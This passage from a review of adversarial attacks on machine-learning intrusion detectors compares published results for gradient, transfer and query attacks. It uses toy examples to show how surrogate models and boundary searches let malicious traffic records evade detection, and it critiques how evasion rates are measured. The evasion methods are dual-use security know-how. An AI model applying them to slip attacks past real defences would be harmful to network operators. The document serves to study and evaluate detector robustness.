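Accuracy levelled off at 47% while the budget grew fifteenfold, whereas an attack that changed every correct label would have driven it towards zero. This suggests that the network was giving almost all the perturbed records the same label. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether that label was "benign", which would mean evasion was close to total, or "malicious", which would mean the attack caused false alarms and hid nothing.

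Heydari and Nyarko also tested a random forest, whose accuracy fell from 87% to 70% at the 1% budget and to 49% at 5%. They conclude that the forest is more robust to small perturbations, but they don't explain how they computed perturbations for a model without a gradient. If the perturbations came from the neural network, the comparison is weak evidence for that conclusion.

Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, report a much steeper fall on the same dataset. Their undefended network, with hidden layers of 256 and 128 units, had an accuracy of 94.2%. FGSM reduced it to 12.5% and PGD to 8.9%. They count every wrong label as a success for the attacker, which gives PGD a "success rate" of 91.1%. Accuracy could fall to 8.9% only if many benign records were also mislabelled.

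Nasir and colleagues scaled each feature by its standard deviation, not its range, so their budget of 0.3 is not directly comparable to the usual 0.1. When a column has a few enormous values, its standard deviation is far smaller than its range. Suppose 999 connections out of 1,000 carry 1,000 bytes and one carries 10 million. The standard deviation is then about 316,000 bytes, so a budget of 0.3 allows a change of about 95,000 bytes. On a min-max scale, a budget of 0.1 would allow a change of about one million bytes.

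Their PGD attack was also weaker than its budget allowed. It took ten steps of 0.01 from a random starting point, so it could move a feature by at most 0.1 from that point. More steps might have lowered accuracy further.

In *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Soltani, Nejadshamsi and colleagues (2026) used FGSM to change only the features they thought an attacker could alter. The attack had almost no effect on their multilayer perceptron. Its F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, fell from 78.9% to 78.8% on NSL-KDD and from 81.0% to 79.2% on UNSW-NB15.

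This experiment can't show whether a realistic restriction removes the threat. Soltani and colleagues don't state epsilon, so FGSM may have been allowed only very small changes. Some of their other classifiers scored higher under attack. On NSL-KDD, the F1 score of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a record according to the most similar training records, rose from 77.1% to 83.6%. The perturbed test set may therefore contain a different mix of records from the unaltered one. The perceptron also did worse, with an F1 score of 71.5%, against records from a generative network trained to produce evasive traffic, so it was not immune to perturbation in general.

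The table gives the white-box results for neural networks that include a figure from before the attack.

| Study | Dataset | Attack and budget | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roshan and colleagues | CIC-IDS2017 | FGSM, not stated | Accuracy | 98.5% | 58.0% |
| Roshan and colleagues | CIC-IDS2017 | PGD, not stated | Accuracy | 98.5% | 56.8% |
| Heydari and Nyarko | UNSW-NB15 | PGD, 1% of range | Accuracy | 79% | 50% |
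| Heydari and Nyarko | UNSW-NB15 | PGD, 10% of range | Accuracy | 79% | 47% |
| Nasir and colleagues | UNSW-NB15 | FGSM, 0.3 standard deviations | Accuracy | 94.2% | 12.5% |
| Nasir and colleagues | UNSW-NB15 | PGD, 0.3 standard deviations | Accuracy | 94.2% | 8.9% |
| Soltani and colleagues | NSL-KDD | FGSM on some features, not stated | F1 | 78.9% | 78.8% |
| Soltani and colleagues | UNSW-NB15 | FGSM on some features, not stated | F1 | 81.0% | 79.2% |

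On UNSW-NB15 alone, losses range from two to 85 points. The studies differ in budget, scaling, network, choice of test records and measure, so readers can't tell from the table which difference matters most.

### One budget and 160 kinds of detector

Merzouk ran a more controlled test, applying the same two attacks with the same budgets to many detectors. The detectors were trained by reinforcement learning. Each one receives one record at a time, labels it "benign" or "malicious", and earns +1 for a correct label and −1 for a wrong one. The label doesn't affect which record comes next, so each detector is in effect an ordinary neural-network classifier trained in an unusual way, and gradient attacks work on it as they do on any other.

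Merzouk used five training algorithms. Deep Q-networks (DQN) and a variant called QRDQN learn to predict the reward for each label. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and advantage actor-critic (A2C) directly adjust the probability of choosing each label. For each algorithm, Merzouk built networks with 1, 2, 4 or 8 hidden layers and 32, 64, 128 or 256 units per layer. This gave 160 configurations across NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15. Merzouk trained each configuration 70 times, producing 11,200 detectors, and averaged the results.

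FGSM and BIM perturbed only the malicious test records, with budgets of up to 0.1 and no restriction on which features they could change. The outcome is therefore a true evasion rate. These are the averages for the widest networks on UNSW-NB15 at ε = 0.1, with FGSM first and BIM second:

| Training algorithm | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 99% / 99% | 99% / 99% | 48% / 92% | 67% / 92% |
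| QRDQN | 99% / 99% | 99% / 99% | 92% / 97% | 74% / 87% |
| PPO | 96% / 96% | 90% / 96% | 59% / 81% | 40% / 75% |
| TRPO | 10% / 10% | 12% / 13% | 32% / 36% | 87% / 90% |
| A2C | 10% / 10% | 7% / 7% | 7% / 7% | 11% / 12% |

These rates include attacks that the detector would have missed anyway. The F1 score on unaltered records puts an upper limit on their share. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is the detection rate. Since P can't exceed 1, R is at least F1/(2 − F1). The A2C detectors in the table have F1 scores of 0.94 or 0.95, so they missed at most about 11% of attacks before any perturbation. Their evasion rates of 7% to 12% may therefore be barely higher than their ordinary miss rates. The one-layer DQN detector has an F1 score of 0.95, so it missed at most 10% of attacks before the perturbation, compared with 99% after it.

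These results suggest that an attack with full knowledge and a budget of 0.1 usually gets most malicious records past an undefended network. Near-total evasion is common but not universal. Of the 160 average evasion rates for BIM, 33 are 99% and 30 are below 50%. All 30 low rates belong to A2C detectors or to TRPO detectors on UNSW-NB15. Against the other three algorithms, BIM's average never fell below 58%.

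No detector trained on NSL-KDD resisted evasion as well as the best ones trained on UNSW-NB15. The lowest evasion rate on NSL-KDD was 38%, for an A2C network with one layer of 32 units. Its F1 score was 0.83, so it may have missed up to 29% of the attacks even without perturbation.

All 16 TRPO configurations had an F1 score of 0.95 on UNSW-NB15's unaltered test records. Under BIM, their evasion rates ranged from 10% to 90%, and the deepest networks were the most vulnerable. The F1 scores therefore could not be used to predict which detectors were easiest to evade.

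For DQN, QRDQN and PPO, deeper networks missed more attacks than shallow ones when the perturbation budget (epsilon) was small. As the budget grew, the evasion rate of the shallow networks rose faster and overtook that of the deep ones. A study that tests only one epsilon could therefore rank the same two detectors in either order, depending on the value used.

PPO's evasion rates in the table fall partly because its training often failed in larger networks. With four layers of 256 units, its average F1 score was only 0.78. The evasion rate for that configuration is therefore an average over both working and poorly trained detectors.

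Merzouk found that wider networks were generally more vulnerable, especially on UNSW-NB15 and in deeper networks. With eight layers, widening a TRPO network from 32 to 256 units raised FGSM's evasion rate from 37% to 87%. A2C showed the opposite pattern on UNSW-NB15, where the same widening of a one-layer network lowered the rate from 57% to 10%.

Merzouk attributes the A2C result to underfitting, where a network is too simple to capture the patterns in its data. The 32-unit network had an F1 score of only 0.83 on unaltered records, compared with 0.94 for the 256-unit one. A detector that has learned poorly to tell benign from malicious traffic is easy to fool. A network can also overfit, memorising its training records so closely that it does worse on new ones. Merzouk argues that overfitting, too, makes a network more sensitive to small perturbations. The A2C results on NSL-KDD fit this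 argument, since the larger networks had lower F1 scores on the test set and higher evasion rates.

Merzouk acknowledges that underfitting and overfitting don't explain all the differences. TRPO's larger networks performed no worse on UNSW-NB15's test set, so they didn't show the usual sign of overfitting, yet they were by far the most vulnerable TRPO networks. The one-layer DQN networks had the best test scores of the DQN group but let through 99% of the attacks.

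BIM's average evasion rate was about 10% higher than FGSM's. Most of the gain came from deep networks, where FGSM's single step is more likely to go wrong. The clearest case was the DQN network with four layers of 256 units, which seemed to stop half the attacks under FGSM but let 92% through under BIM with the same budget. Testing this detector only with FGSM would have overstated its robustness.

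It is also unclear whether the A2C networks are truly robust. BIM did no better than FGSM against the wide A2C networks with up to four layers. Their outputs may change so little with their inputs that no change of 0.1 per feature is enough for evasion, which would be real robustness at that budget. Or their outputs may be so close to 0 or 1 that the gradient is too small to guide either attack. Carlini and Wagner broke a defence of this second kind by using the network's raw scores, so running their attack on the A2C detectors would help to tell the two explanations apart.

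Merzouk's attacks could change every feature, but only by a limited amount. Real attackers have no such limit. For example, running a flood more slowly can lower `count` in NSL-KDD from 256 connections to 10, a change of 0.48 in scaled units, which is nearly five times the largest change Merzouk's attacks could make. Merzouk describes the freedom to change every feature as a worst case for the defender and infers that the detectors "can only be more robust" in real use, but this follows only if real attackers are held to the same limit.

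## Black-box experiments: transfer and queries

The attacks described so far used the target's own gradients, which an intruder would rarely have. In black-box experiments, the attacker works without them, either computing a perturbation on a surrogate model and applying it to the target, or submitting records to the target and using its outputs to guide the attack. Both methods also work on decision trees and random forests, which have no usable gradient.

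### Why a perturbation can fool a second model

Perturbations can transfer between models of different designs. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) attributes this to the tendency of models trained on similar data to divide the input space in similar ways.

The toy detector from earlier shows how this can work. Its weights for `src_bytes`, `count`, `serror_rate` and `logged_in` are −4, 2, 3 and −2. Suppose an attacker who can't see them trains a surrogate and gets weights of −3, 3, 2 and −1, with a constant of −2.8. The flood record scores 0.5 on the surrogate and 0.8 on the target, so both label it malicious. The surrogate's weights all differ from the target's but have the same signs. FGSM uses only the signs, so attacking the surrogate produces the same record as attacking the target directly. As before, an ε of 0.1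 is enough to evade the target.

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) identifies three influences on transfer. The first is the size of the target's gradient, since a small change to the input raises the loss more when the gradient is large. The second is gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For the toy pair it is 0.94. The third is the variability of the surrogate's loss, which is how much the loss at a given point would change if the attacker retrained the surrogate on a fresh sample of data. When variability is high, the attack may depend on quirks of one training run that the target doesn't share.

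A simple surrogate can be better than a sophisticated one. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023), which studied image classifiers, links transfer to smooth surrogates, whose slopes change little from point to point, and notes that smoother models are less complex. Logistic regression, which has the same form as the toy detector, is about as smooth as a classifier can be.

*Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) compared three surrogate models for crafting perturbations against classifiers built on large language models: logistic regression, a neural network and XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. Across five datasets, perturbations from logistic regression succeeded 50.5% of the time on average, and those from XGBoost 50.1%. On UNSW-NB15 the rates were lower,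 at 34% for logistic regression, 40% for the neural network and 29% for XGBoost.

### What the surrogate and the target share

In the standard transfer experiment, researchers train both the target and the surrogate themselves and usually give them different designs. For example, *Comparative Analysis of Black-Box Targeted Adversarial Attacks on DL-Based NIDS* (Zafar, Malik and Haque, 2026) used a target with three hidden layers and a surrogate with two wider ones.

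But the models usually have almost everything else in common. In that experiment, both learned from the same dataset, CICDDoS2019, and took the same 80 features as input. Each thing the two models share makes transfer easier:

- **The dataset.** Both models see the same attack tools on the same laboratory network, so they can learn the same shortcuts. A surrogate trained on NSL-KDD can discover that IRC connections are nearly always benign there, and the target has probably learned this too.
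- **The features.** A perturbation is a list of changes to particular columns. If the target uses other columns, the attacker can't even submit the altered vector.
- **The scaling.** On NSL-KDD's min-max scale, a `src_bytes` of 0.1 represents 138 million bytes. On a logarithmic scale with the same maximum, it represents about seven.
- **The training records.** When both models learn from identical rows, they also pick up the same accidents of sampling.

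Some researchers relax one of these conditions. In *Protecting network intrusion detection systems from evasion attacks*, Debicha trains separate attacker-side and defender-side models on partitions of the data. The models share no rows, but their data still comes from the same network, attack tools and feature extractor. In *Toward Realistic Adversarial Attacks in IDS* (2025), the surrogate uses four features (duration, total packets, bytes in and bytes out). The target, a random forest, uses those four plus bytes per second and packets per second. Both extra features can be calculated from the other four, so the surrogate lacks very little of the target's information.

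Most transfer experiments therefore test an attacker who doesn't know the target's weights but knows nearly everything about how its owner built it. They don't test whether an outsider could obtain matching data.

### Transfer experiments from 2017 to 2026

Rigaki (2017), in *Adversarial Deep Learning Against Intrusion Detection Classifiers*, ran one of the earliest of these tests. Rigaki computed FGSM and JSMA perturbations on a neural network trained on NSL-KDD and tried them on a decision tree, a random forest, a support vector machine and a vote among classifiers. Accuracy fell by 5% to 28%, with a change of only 6.25% to each record. If that figure refers to the share of features altered, it means seven or eight of the roughly 120 columns. The losses are modest compared with those in white-box experiments, and combining the classifiers didn't reliably reduce them.

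Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras report in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms* that Yang and colleagues (2018) reduced a multilayer perceptron's performance with three attacks: one through a surrogate model, one through queries using the ZOO algorithm, and one with records from a generative network. Pacheco and Sun (2021) extended the comparison to UNSW-NB15. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) measured transfer on NSL-KDD for perturbations that respect protocol rules.

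In the largest comparison, *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026) ran eight adversarial attacks on one surrogate and tested the resulting examples on fifteen detectors. The study used 6.3 million records from NF-UQ-NIDS, which merges several intrusion datasets into a common format based on NetFlow, a standard for summarising connections. The records covered twenty types of network attack and were min-max scaled. The surrogate, a neural network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, was also one of the fifteen detectors, so only fourteen of the results for each attack measure transfer.

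PGD, FGSM and DeepFool transferred best, with median evasion rates between 82% and 88% across the detectors. HopSkipJump averaged 53% and the Euclidean version of Carlini-Wagner 47%. ZOO did worse, and JSMA and the L∞ version of Carlini-Wagner had the lowest medians. HopSkipJump and ZOO are query attacks, but Alatawi ran them against the surrogate and transferred the results, so their figures don't measure how well they work when querying a target directly.

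Alatawi doesn't list an evasion rate for each detector, but the rates follow from other figures in the paper. The unaltered test set has 230,879 malicious records, and the surrogate detected 92% of them. Alatawi then added 205,224 perturbed records, in equal numbers from each attack, and the surrogate's detection rate on the mixture was 57%. If it still caught 92% of the unaltered records, it caught only about 18% of the perturbed ones, which makes its evasion rate 82%. The same calculation for other detectors gives these figures, accurate to about two percentage points:

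| Detector | Detection rate before | Evasion rate, average of eight attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network used as surrogate | 92% | 82% |
| Random forest | 97% | 71% |
| Extra trees (a more randomised forest) | 97% | 65% |
| Single decision tree | 97% | 63% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 97% | 63% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 97% | 52% |
| Logistic regression | 78% | 45% |
| A second neural network | 91% | 32% |
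| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 98% | 25% |

These rates average 56% across all fifteen detectors. Alatawi gives that figure in the body of the paper but 41% in the abstract, and the calculation supports 56%.

The ranking doesn't fit the idea that perturbations transfer best between similar models. The second neural network, with one hidden layer of 100 units, let through less than half as many perturbed records as the random forest. XGBoost and LightGBM, the two targets most similar in design, were far apart. Poor detection of unperturbed attacks also accounts for part of the evasion rate of some weaker detectors. A linear discriminant model, for instance, had an evasion rate of about 72% but had missed 57% of the attacks before they were perturbed.

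Evasion remained common when detectors were combined. Alatawi built three ensembles from nine of the best detectors, one of which was the surrogate itself. Over all eight attacks, the evasion rate was 60% for a majority vote, 55% for an average of the detectors' probabilities, and 52% for a further classifier trained on their outputs. Across the three ensembles, PGD reached 98% and FGSM 95%, while JSMA reached 13% and the L∞ version of Carlini-Wagner 9%. A vote helps when its members make different mistakes, but these detectors mostly failed on the same PGD records.

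### Why coarse perturbations transfer better

FGSM and PGD usually move a record well past the surrogate's decision boundary. Attacks that stop at the boundary are more likely to fail on the target, because its boundary is in a different place.

In the toy example, the shortest perturbation that reaches the surrogate's boundary is about (0.065, −0.065, −0.043, 0.022). It lowers the target's score from 0.8 to only about 0.23, so the target still labels the record malicious. FGSM's larger change made both models misclassify the record. The attacker could also evade the target by extending the smaller perturbation in the same direction until the surrogate's score was −0.25, which would bring the target's score just below zero. Carlini-Wagner's confidence parameter serves this purpose, and an experiment that leaves it at zero is weak evidence of how well that attack could transfer.

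JSMA can also fail to transfer because it changes only the few features that matter most to the surrogate, and the target may give those features little weight. Changing many features reduces this risk, because some of them are likely to matter to the target.

The low rates may also be partly due to attacks that failed on the surrogate and so had nothing to transfer. Each of Alatawi's eight attacks contributed exactly 25,653 test records, which suggests that the failures stayed in the count. *Evaluation and Detection of Adversarial Attacks in ML-based NIDS* (Alatwi, 2024), an earlier thesis by the same researcher, makes this explanation more plausible. It tested white-box attacks on neural networks trained on two other datasets, one from a sensor network and one from internet-connected devices. An L∞ version of Carlini-Wagner evaded detection only 2% of the time, even with full access to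 the target. BIM and PGD, among the most successful attacks, changed more than 85% of the features on average.

Zafar and colleagues' results also show that finely tuned attacks can transfer. Their Carlini-Wagner perturbations cut the target's accuracy by 31% and their JSMA perturbations by 27%. (Those figures come from the abstract, and the introduction gives 42% and 37%.)

The size of the coarse perturbations may explain much of why most detectors changed their output. Alatawi doesn't state the perturbation budget, epsilon. In the thesis, BIM turned features that can only be 0 or 1 into values as low as −0.3 and as high as 1.3, which would fit a budget of 0.3. If the later experiment used a similar budget, PGD and FGSM could move every feature by almost a third of its range.

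DeepFool is the exception, since it is designed to stop at the boundary but transferred as well as PGD. One possible reason is how the software ran it. DeepFool divides the model's output by its slope to decide how far to move. Alatawi's surrogate ends by converting its raw scores into probabilities, which barely change when a network is very confident. In the toy detector, a record with z = 8 is 1.39 from the boundary. If DeepFool used the difference between the two probabilities instead of z, its first step would be about 260 long, because it would be dividing by a slope close to zero. The label would change at once and the loop would end, leaving the record far beyond the boundary. In the thesis, DeepFool altered more than half the features and produced values outside their valid range, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

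### Attacks that query the target

An attacker who can submit records to the target classifier can use its responses to locate the decision boundary instead of guessing. Some query attacks need the classifier's scores, and others need only its labels.

ZOO, short for zeroth-order optimisation, needs scores. It follows the Carlini-Wagner method but estimates the slopes by trial. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, give the formula:

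slope for feature i ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here f is the score, h is a small number, and eᵢ is a vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. ZOO raises one feature slightly, lowers it slightly, and compares the two scores. With h = 0.01, raising `count` in the toy flood record gives a malicious probability of 0.6942, and lowering it gives 0.6857. The estimated slope is 0.43, which is correct to two decimal places. Each estimate takes two queries, so a full gradient for an NSL-KDD record with 121 columns would require 242. To save queries, ZOO updates randomly chosen features instead of estimating the full gradient first.

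The Boundary attack needs only the target's labels. It starts with a record that the target already labels benign, however different it is from the malicious one. It then takes small random steps along the decision boundary and towards the malicious record, keeping each step only if the label stays benign. The attacker therefore has a record that evades detection throughout, and uses queries to make it more like the malicious one.

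HopSkipJump speeds up this search. Take the decision tree from earlier, which labels a record malicious if `serror_rate` is above 0.5 and `count` is above 0.2. The malicious record has a `serror_rate` of 0.9 and a `count` of 0.5, and the attack starts from a benign record with values of 0 and 0.02. It proceeds as follows:

1. It tests the midpoint of the line between the two records, where `serror_rate` is 0.45. The answer is "benign", so the boundary lies closer to the malicious record. Halving the remaining distance four more times locates the boundary to within about 3% of the line's length, near a `serror_rate` of 0.5 and a `count` of 0.29.
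2. It tries small random changes around that point. Lowering `serror_rate` makes the label benign and raising it makes it malicious, while small changes to `count` have no effect. The average of these answers gives the direction of the boundary.
3. It steps into the benign region in that direction and searches again along the line to the malicious record.

Each round brings `count` closer to its original value of 0.5, until the only change left is a `serror_rate` just below 0.5, a change of 0.4. Lowering `count` to 0.2 would have been a change of only 0.3, but the attack missed this option because of where it started. Label-only attacks find a small perturbation near their starting point, which may not be the smallest one.

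No part of this procedure requires a slope at the original record, where ZOO would estimate a slope of zero.

When an attack has no distance limit, the size of the change is more informative than the evasion rate, as with DeepFool. Zhang and colleagues ran label-only attacks that could alter only 22 features, mostly related to timing, by no more than about 20%. The success rate never exceeded 35.7%.

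### Nine classifiers on NSL-KDD

A 2024 experiment compared transfer and query attacks on nine classifiers trained on NSL-KDD, using the dataset's official test set. For the transfer attacks, the researchers first ran PGD on two surrogates of their own, a logistic regression and a neural network. They needed budgets of 0.15 and 0.18 to fool the surrogates every time. They then computed perturbations with larger budgets, 0.3 and 0.4, and tried them on the nine targets. For the query attacks, they ran ZOO and the Boundary attack for 50 iterations each and kept HopSkipJump's default settings.

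They counted only records that the target had classified correctly before the attack, and they treated any change of label as a success, so the rates include benign records that the target then flagged as malicious. In the table, "moderate" means a success rate between 25% and 75%.

| Target | Transfer from logistic regression | ZOO | Boundary and HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 100% | High | Over 86% |
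| Neural network | 100% | High | Over 86% |
| Support vector machine, straight boundary | 100% | Failed | Over 86% |
| Support vector machine, curved boundary | 100% | 0% | About 53% |
| Decision tree | 82% at ε = 0.3, 47% at ε = 0.4 | Failed | Over 86% |
| Random forest | Relatively low | Failed | Over 86% |
| XGBoost | 84% | Moderate | Over 86% |
| Nearest neighbours | Relatively low | Failed | Over 86%, with large changes |
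| Label spreading | Low | Moderate | Over 86%, with large changes |

(Label spreading, like the nearest-neighbour method, classifies a record by the known records around it.)

Logistic regression was a better surrogate than the neural network against every target except the random forest, which is consistent with the argument about smooth surrogates. Unexpectedly, a larger budget made the attack on the decision tree less successful. The researchers suggested that the perturbations had overfitted to the surrogate. Another possible explanation is that a tree divides the feature space into many boxes, so a record that moves further can pass through a benign box and end up in a malicious one.

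ZOO's failures are poor evidence of robustness. It failed against the linear support vector machine, yet every perturbation generated on logistic regression fooled the same model. A linear support vector machine has a usable gradient, so ZOO should have been able to estimate it if it received continuous scores. It may have received only labels, which rarely change when the input changes slightly.

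The researchers reported that HopSkipJump needed far fewer queries than the Boundary attack but took longer to run. They didn't report how many queries each attack used. They also tested a compromise between transfer and queries, in which PGD ran on the surrogate and checked each intermediate record against the target, using one query per step for up to 2,000 steps. With the logistic regression surrogate, this succeeded about as often as ordinary transfer with 10,000 steps and no queries.

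The label-only attacks did not need to change any feature by more than 0.2, except against the two neighbour-based models. Even 0.2 is twice the usual budget of 0.1.

### Do decision trees and forests withstand direct attack?

Researchers often present tree-based classifiers as a safer choice. *SHIELD-IDS* (2026), for example, adds XGBoost and LightGBM to a group of detectors partly because an attacker can learn almost nothing from their gradients. Transfer results have sometimes supported this view. In *Comprehensive Botnet Detection by Mitigating Adversarial Attacks* (2024), perturbations computed on a neural network fooled a decision tree and a random forest consistently less often than they fooled the network.

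But a surrogate's failure is weak evidence of the target's weakness. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) tested this on handwritten digits by computing adversarial examples on one neural network and measuring how often each fooled 100 other neural networks and 100 random forests. The correlation between the two rates was only 0.24. A perturbation's success on neural networks is therefore a poor guide to its success on forests, and a forest may resist the perturbations that fool neural networks but be vulnerable to others.

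Direct queries test the tree ensemble itself, but the results depend on the attack algorithm. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) attacked XGBoost on UNSW-NB15 with ZOO and with Square Attack, which tries random changes within the perturbation budget and keeps those that move the model's score toward a misclassification. XGBoost's accuracy was 97.4% before the attacks and, averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations, 88.6% under ZOO and 29.9% under Square Attack. These are accuracies on a sample of 300 test records, not evasion rates, but the gap is large enough to show that ZOO missed most of the model's weakness.

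ZOO did worse than Square Attack despite a larger query budget, nearly 900 per record at each epsilon against 150. Its small probes rarely cross a threshold in any tree, so the estimated slopes are mostly zero and the direction of the step is close to random. Square Attack makes larger changes, which can cross thresholds. More queries don't help ZOO with this problem. When Rajhans and Khawarev increased it from 20 steps to 200 on a second dataset, of phishing links, XGBoost's average accuracy stayed at 92.0%. The random forest was somewhat more vulnerable to ZOO, with an average accuracy of 80.6% on UNSW-NB15, perhaps because averaging 200 trees gives a score with many small steps instead of a few large ones.

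The evidence so far suggests that tree models look robust mainly when researchers test them with poorly suited attacks. The random forest in the nine-classifier experiment resisted transfer attacks and ZOO but not HopSkipJump, and Alatawi's forest failed even against transfer attacks.

Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, found the opposite. Zaro trained a random forest, XGBoost, a convolutional network and a transformer, a network that weighs each feature against the others, on a corrected release of CIC-IDS2017. The attacks could change 42 of the 82 features, those that Zaro judged to be at least partly under the attacker's control. Zaro took logarithms of the features for the attacks, so the budget limits a change by a factor and not by a number of bytes. The largest budget, 0.5, let a typical feature grow about fivefold. The query attack, SimBA, raises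 or lowers one feature at a time by the full budget and keeps the change if the malicious score falls. The table gives detection rates at that budget:

| Detector | PGD, transferred | PGD, white-box | SimBA queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 75.8% | 22.0% | 18.7% |
| Transformer | 97.4% | 82.4% | 66.7% |
| Random forest | 100.0% | Not possible | 99.8% |
| XGBoost | 99.9% | Not possible | 99.3% |

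The transfer results made the neural networks look much more robust than they were. The convolutional network detected three-quarters of the adversarial records computed against a surrogate but only about a fifth of those computed against it directly. SimBA did better than white-box PGD, although PGD had more information. Part of SimBA's advantage may come from its test sample, which was smaller and had a larger share of the rare attack types on which the neural networks were least robust.

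The detection rates of the two tree models hardly changed. SimBA might step over a narrow benign region, so Zaro wrote a search that reads the thresholds out of the trees and tries values just above and below them. XGBoost and the random forest still detected at least 99.2% of the records. Zaro then replaced the search with an exact method, which turns every threshold into a yes-or-no variable and uses a solver either to find an evading record within the budget or to prove that none exists. On samples of up to 200 flows per attack type, the solver proved that evasion within the budget was impossible for at least 98.8% of the records against the forest and 99.3% against XGBoost.

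A proof of this kind rules out a weak attack as the explanation, so the robustness is real within Zaro's limits. Those limits are the most likely reason the results differ from those of the other experiments. Zaro suggests, without testing it, that many of the trees' decisions depend on the server's replies and on TCP flags, which the attacks could not change. Rajhans and Khawarev's attacks and those in the nine-classifier experiment could change any column.

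The alarm threshold probably matters as well. Many classifiers label a record malicious when its score exceeds 0.5, so an attacker would have to change the output of about half the trees in a forest of 100. Zaro set each threshold so that only 1% of benign flows would raise an alarm. These detectors separate the two classes almost perfectly, so that threshold may be far below 0.5. If it were 0.05, the attacker would have to change the output of about 95 trees. Repeating the exact search with every feature free to change, and again with the threshold at 0.5, would show how much of the trees' robustness comes from the limits on which features can change and how much from the threshold.

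## How the evasion rates are computed

Researchers compute "attack success" in several ways, so some of the disagreement between their results comes from the calculation rather than the detectors. The same attack on the same detector can have a success rate near 0% or near 100%, depending on which records are included and which wrong labels count as a success.

### Accuracy and the benign records

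The larger the share of benign records in the test set, the higher accuracy stays when malicious records evade detection. If a detector correctly labels all of 820 benign and 180 malicious records, and an attack then makes every malicious record pass as benign, accuracy falls from 100% to 82%. With 180 benign and 820 malicious records, the same attack would reduce accuracy to 18%.

Balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of benign records labelled benign, doesn't depend on the mix of attack and benign records. But it falls by only half as much as the detection rate, so in both test sets it would drop from 100% to 50% even though the detector now misses every attack.

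Perturbing the benign records as well has the opposite effect. Suppose that of 1,000 malicious records 600 now pass as benign, and that of 1,000 benign records 900 now raise an alarm. The evasion rate is 60%, but accuracy is 25%, and a paper that counts every wrong label would report a success rate of 75%. A reader who knows only the accuracy can't work out the evasion rate, which could be anywhere from 50%, if all 500 correct labels belong to malicious records, to 100%, if none do. The 91.1% "success rate" that Nasir and colleagues give for PGD also counts every wrong label.

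### Wrong attack types

Some detectors also name the type of attack. Suppose such a detector receives 1,000 perturbed malicious records and labels 300 as benign, 400 as the wrong type of attack and 300 correctly. Counting any wrong label gives a success rate of 70%, but the evasion rate is 30%, since the other 700 records still raise an alert. A wrong type can still matter if it leads an analyst to treat a serious attack as a minor one. Alatawi counts a perturbed record as a success only if the detector labels it normal, which avoids counting wrong attack types as evasions.

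The evasion rate also depends on whether the attack is targeted. Alatwi ran targeted attacks, which aimed for the label "benign", and untargeted ones against a detector trained on sensor-network traffic. BIM had an evasion rate of 84.6% when targeted and 19.8% when untargeted, and HopSkipJump had 100% and 28.1%. The two versions should do about equally well against a detector with only two labels, because leaving one label means reaching the other. The gap may have arisen because this detector distinguished several types of attack and the untargeted versions often moved a record from one type to another.

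### Records that the detector already missed

Consider a detector that catches 750 of 1,000 malicious records, which is typical for NSL-KDD's official test set. Perturbing all 1,000 makes it miss another 150. Three different figures describe this result:

- 40%, if the researchers divide all 400 missed records by 1,000
- 20%, if they count only the records that the detector had caught, 150 out of 750
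- 15 percentage points, if they subtract the new detection rate from the old one

The first figure, the evasion rate as defined at the outset, is the share of malicious traffic that gets through. It would have been 25% even without perturbation, so the second figure is a better measure of the attack algorithm. The three figures are nearly the same for a detector that misses very little unperturbed malicious traffic.

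Alatwi is unusual in listing the miss rate for unaltered records next to the evasion rates. This miss rate was 2% on the sensor-network data and 0.06% on the second dataset. The targeted L∞ version of Carlini-Wagner had the same rates, so it apparently caused no additional misses. The targeted version of ZOO had an evasion rate of 1.4% on the sensor-network data, so perturbing the records made them slightly easier to detect.

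The plain evasion rate can also make different results look alike. In Alatawi's transfer experiment, the random forest and the linear discriminant model had almost the same evasion rate, but the perturbations raised the miss rate by about 68 percentage points for the forest and only 15 for the linear model, which already missed most attacks without them.

### An attack that may have flipped every decision

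In *A Deeper Analysis of Adversarial Examples in Intrusion Detection*, Merzouk, Cuppens and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network on NSL-KDD and perturbed only the malicious test records. FGSM and JSMA lowered the detection rate from 75.11% to the same figure, 24.88%.

The two rates add up to 99.99%. Put another way, out of every 10,000 malicious records the network missed 2,489 before the attack and caught 2,488 after it. The likeliest explanation is that the attack reversed practically every decision, so that the records the network had caught now passed as benign and the ones it had missed now raised an alarm. The published rates would also fit a more ordinary outcome, in which about a third of the detected records resisted the attack and the missed ones stayed missed:

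| Per 10,000 malicious records | Every decision reversed | Missed records stay missed |
|---|---|---|
| Detected before and after | 0 | 2,488 |
| Detected before, missed after | 7,511 | 5,023 |
| Missed before, detected after | 2,488 | 0 |
| Missed before and after | 1 | 2,489 |
| Evasion rate among detected records | 100% | 67% |

Merzouk's thesis repeats the experiment on three datasets and the two numbers match on all of them, which suggests that the match is not a coincidence. On NSL-KDD, the new network missed 25.80% of the attacks before FGSM and detected 25.80% after it. On UNSW-NB15 both figures were 11.99%, and on CIDDS-001, a dataset from 2017, they were 0.48% and 0.47%. BIM and JSMA gave the same results as FGSM to within 0.01 percentage points.

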